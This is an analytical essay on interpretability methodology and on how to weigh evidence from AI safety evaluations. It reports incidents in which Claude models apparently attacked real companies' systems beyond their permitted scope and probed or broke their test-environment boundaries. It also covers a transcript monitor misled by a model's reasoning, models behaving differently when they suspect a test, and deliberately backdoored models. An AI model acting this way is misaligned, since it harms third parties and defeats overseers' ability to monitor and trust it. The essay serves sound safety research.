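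The idea of "true enough" suits interpretability because every explanation simplifies. "One direction controls refusal" may be true enough for an engineer who wants a model to refuse less often, but it is not for an overseer who has to decide whether a new jailbreak could bypass that direction.

Barrett and colleagues propose testing decision-makers on whether they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. They applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and to the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They devised tests but did not give them to anyone, so nobody knows yet whether the tests can distinguish a person who understands from one who only feels confident. The data scientists who accepted an artificial spike at age 38 would probably have signed a Personal Understanding Statement, but might well have failed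 a prediction test.

### Three positions on what counts as success

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to first state the quantity that a claim requires, then ask whether the evidence determines it. Not every purpose requires a unique explanation, in their view. A classifier only needs a representation that keeps the two classes separable, and steering may only need the right group of directions, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires isolating the individual element. They argue that when an assumption is stated, engineers know what to check before deployment and what kind of failure to expect if the assumption is wrong.

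Mechanistic realists want to find the algorithm that a network really runs. Their programme is usually called "ambitious interpretability", which Barez and colleagues describe as working towards complete mechanistic understanding. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, a forum post, argues that such understanding could yield guarantees, for example that an AI honestly reports its beliefs. Another argument is that nobody can plan the most important discoveries by starting from their uses. A comment in the same debate gives the example of Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them.

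The pragmatists judge interpretability by its usefulness. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. They now choose a safety problem and measure progress on a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. They recommend starting with simple methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail. They still value curiosity-driven research, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check the result. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking.

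These positions overlap more than their slogans suggest. All three allow an engineer to use a detector that has proved accurate, and none treats a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction score as proof of understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* credits the pragmatists with insisting on real behaviour and data, but argues that both they and the ambitious camp miss something.

The disagreement is about whether success on a proxy task shows what will happen beyond it. Joshi and colleagues say it does only if the proxy rules out other internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that stopped working when the data changed. A pragmatist can reply that a well-chosen proxy can at least fail visibly, while an assumption about identification may go untested for years.

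The cybersecurity incidents support both sides. Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. None of them combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the environment was real. Anthropic might have found this gap by asking which explanations its tests could not tell apart, but only if someone had thought that a model might explain away evidence to finish its task. Anthropic has since added a test with this combination, as a pragmatist would.

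Experience can show whether a proxy task is reliable when real outcomes are frequent. If a company's misuse detectors have worked in practice whenever they passed its proxy task, the company has reason to trust the task, even without a theory of why it works. Nobody can collect such a record for a catastrophe that has never happened, so claims about rare dangers need an argument from identification or from a known mechanism. The realists' guarantees would supply one, but nobody has produced such a guarantee for a large language model.

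### Match the evidence to the use

An explanation that is good enough for one use may be worthless for another.

| Use | Evidence it needs | Tempting substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Flag cases for review | Error rates on cases like those in use | A persuasive label for the detector |
| Change behaviour | The measured effect of the intervention, including side effects | Accurate detection of the behaviour |
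| Name the cause of an incident | Tests on which the rival causes predict different results | A story that fits the record |
| Claim that a dangerous mechanism is absent | A reason to think the search would have found it | A search that found nothing |
| Claim safety in deployment | Evidence that the relation survives new users, prompts and training | Good results in tests |

#### Flagging and changing behaviour

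A detector can be useful even if nobody knows how it works, provided someone has measured its errors on the right kind of case. Anthropic tried one of its monitors, a language model that reads transcripts afterwards, on the incidents. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the investigators removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. For the internal research model, removing the reasoning instead reduced the flags to zero. The monitor's error rate therefore depends on which model it is monitoring and whether it sees that model's reasoning. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that researchers still know little about how well many monitoring techniques work and where they fail.

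An intervention effect is enough for changing behaviour, but it may be short-lived. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55% when it came one turn earlier and 40% when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder it never stopped. An engineer could use this result without knowing the mechanism, but would have to keep repeating the reminder. Even then, the model would continue in a tenth of the reruns.

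#### Naming a cause

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's. The model may not have realized that the company was real, or may have assumed that it had permission. Anthropic distinguished between these explanations by editing the evidence the model saw and rerunning the model.

| Evidence added | Runs in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the real system |
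|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business that was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The cues about permission made a large difference, and the realism cue made almost none. Most of the runs that continued after the notice only read data. These results are much better evidence about the cause than a feature labelled "authorisation" would be, because the two explanations predicted different results. Opus 4.7 had also written openly that its target was real.

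The results for Mythos 5 are harder to interpret. Evidence of realism just before the model committed to uploading the package raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of runs, the same as before. When a line of output stated unambiguously that the server was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs. A belief that the environment was simulated may therefore have mattered, even though the first result seems to rule it out, because mild doubt may not have been enough to overcome it. Anthropic describes biased reasoning, recklessness and a tendency to continue what the model had already started, and it looked for a root cause in training but did not find a single one.

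#### Claiming absence

Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access and contained a fourth incident. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for closer review and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Finding the known incidents again is a useful check of the search, but there are only four. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and known incidents may be unusually easy to find. A stronger check would be to plant many disguised examples and count how many the search finds.

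An analyst who claims that a network contains no mechanism for deception needs evidence that their method would find one. The analyst could train dangerous mechanisms into copies of the model, give the copies to colleagues who do not know what to look for, and report how many they find. Even a high success rate would be evidence only about mechanisms similar to the planted ones. A dictionary of features that mostly misses rare directions could not support the claim.

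#### Claiming safety in deployment

Anthropic considers the misconduct in these incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Its own experiments partly weaken this claim. In simulated tasks from software engineering, data work and system administration, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary of its test environment in 59% of runs. These tasks were impossible to complete without probing or breaking the boundary, and Anthropic doesn't know how often users give Claude such tasks. To support its claim, Anthropic would need to measure how often this happens, or show that Claude respects boundaries whether or not a task is possible. The newer Claude Mythos 5.1 made no attempts in the same test.

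### A constructed example: conduct and the belief in a test

A developer might try to settle the dispute between Anthropic and AISI by looking inside a model. The following example and all its numbers are invented.

The developer gives a model 400 simulated office tasks in which it could gain by breaking a rule. An analyst uses a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that is more active in tests than in ordinary conversations, and names it "test awareness". The developer then sets the feature to zero and repeats the tasks.

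| | Feature intact | Feature suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model mentions a test | 240 of 400 (60%) | 192 of 400 (48%) |
| Runs with misconduct | 8 of 400 (2%) | 9 of 400 (2.25%) |

The safety report contains this claim: "The model's good conduct does not depend on believing that it is being tested, because suppressing its test awareness left its conduct unchanged." Each check shows a different weakness in it.

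| Check | Weakness in the claim |
|---|---|
| Separate measurements from assumptions | The developer measured mentions and misconduct, and assumed that the feature is the belief |
| Find the source of each arrow | The feature may control only whether the model *mentions* a test, while the belief affects conduct by another route |
| Look for common causes | The feature may respond to artificial-looking prompts, which can also change conduct directly |
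| Look for substitutes | Other features may carry the same information, and zero may be an unusual value for this one |
| Test the mapping | The analyst chose the feature because it separated one set of tests from one set of conversations, so it may fail on others |
| Compare with baselines | Nobody knows how often suppressing a random feature, or the right one, would give the same result |
| Ask what will change | All the tasks were simulations, and users will bring different ones |

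The numbers contain a more basic problem. Suppose the model's good conduct depends entirely on its suspicion, so that it never misbehaves when it suspects a test. Suppose also that it mentions a test exactly when it suspects one. To produce 2% misconduct overall, it must misbehave in 5% of the runs without suspicion, since 0.4 × 5% = 2%. After the suppression, 52% of runs are without suspicion, so the expected rate is

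0.52 × 5% = 2.6%

or about 10 runs in 400. If conduct does not depend on suspicion at all, the expected number is 8. The developer observed 9, which says almost nothing about which is true.

More runs would help, but by a standard calculation the developer would need about 10,000 in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 2.6%. If the suppression removed all suspicion, the rate would rise to 5% under complete dependence, and about 600 runs in each condition would be enough. A more effective intervention would therefore help far more than a larger sample, as long as it doesn't damage the model in other ways.

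An unchanged average can also hide opposite effects. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, the newer Claude models took severely harmful actions only when they had said they believed the environment was a simulation, whereas the usual worry is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. If removing suspicion raised misconduct from 1% to 3% in half of the office tasks and lowered it from 3% to 1% in the other half, the average would stay at 2%, so the developer should report each type of task separately.

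The evidence supports a narrower statement:

In 400 simulated office tasks, the model mentioned a test in 60% of runs. Setting one learned feature to zero reduced this to 48%. The misconduct rate was 2% before the change and 2.25% after, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall in that rate of about 1.7 percentage points to a rise of about 2.2. The experiment does not show whether the model's conduct depends on believing that it is being tested.

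Repeating the procedure on models known to behave well only when they suspect a test would strengthen the original claim most. Researchers can train such models, much as they trained one to write insecure code only when the prompt gave a certain year. For each model, the analyst would look for a "test awareness" feature in the same way, suppress it and count the misconduct. This would provide the missing null baseline. If conduct stays unchanged in most of these models too, the method cannot reliably detect the dependence, and the original result is worthless as evidence. If misconduct rises sharply in nearly all of them, an unchanged result in the real model becomes good evidence.

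The developer should train these models in several different ways, because a dependence that researchers put in on purpose may be easier to switch off than one that arose in ordinary training. A claim about deployment would also require an estimate of how often the model suspects it is being tested during real work.
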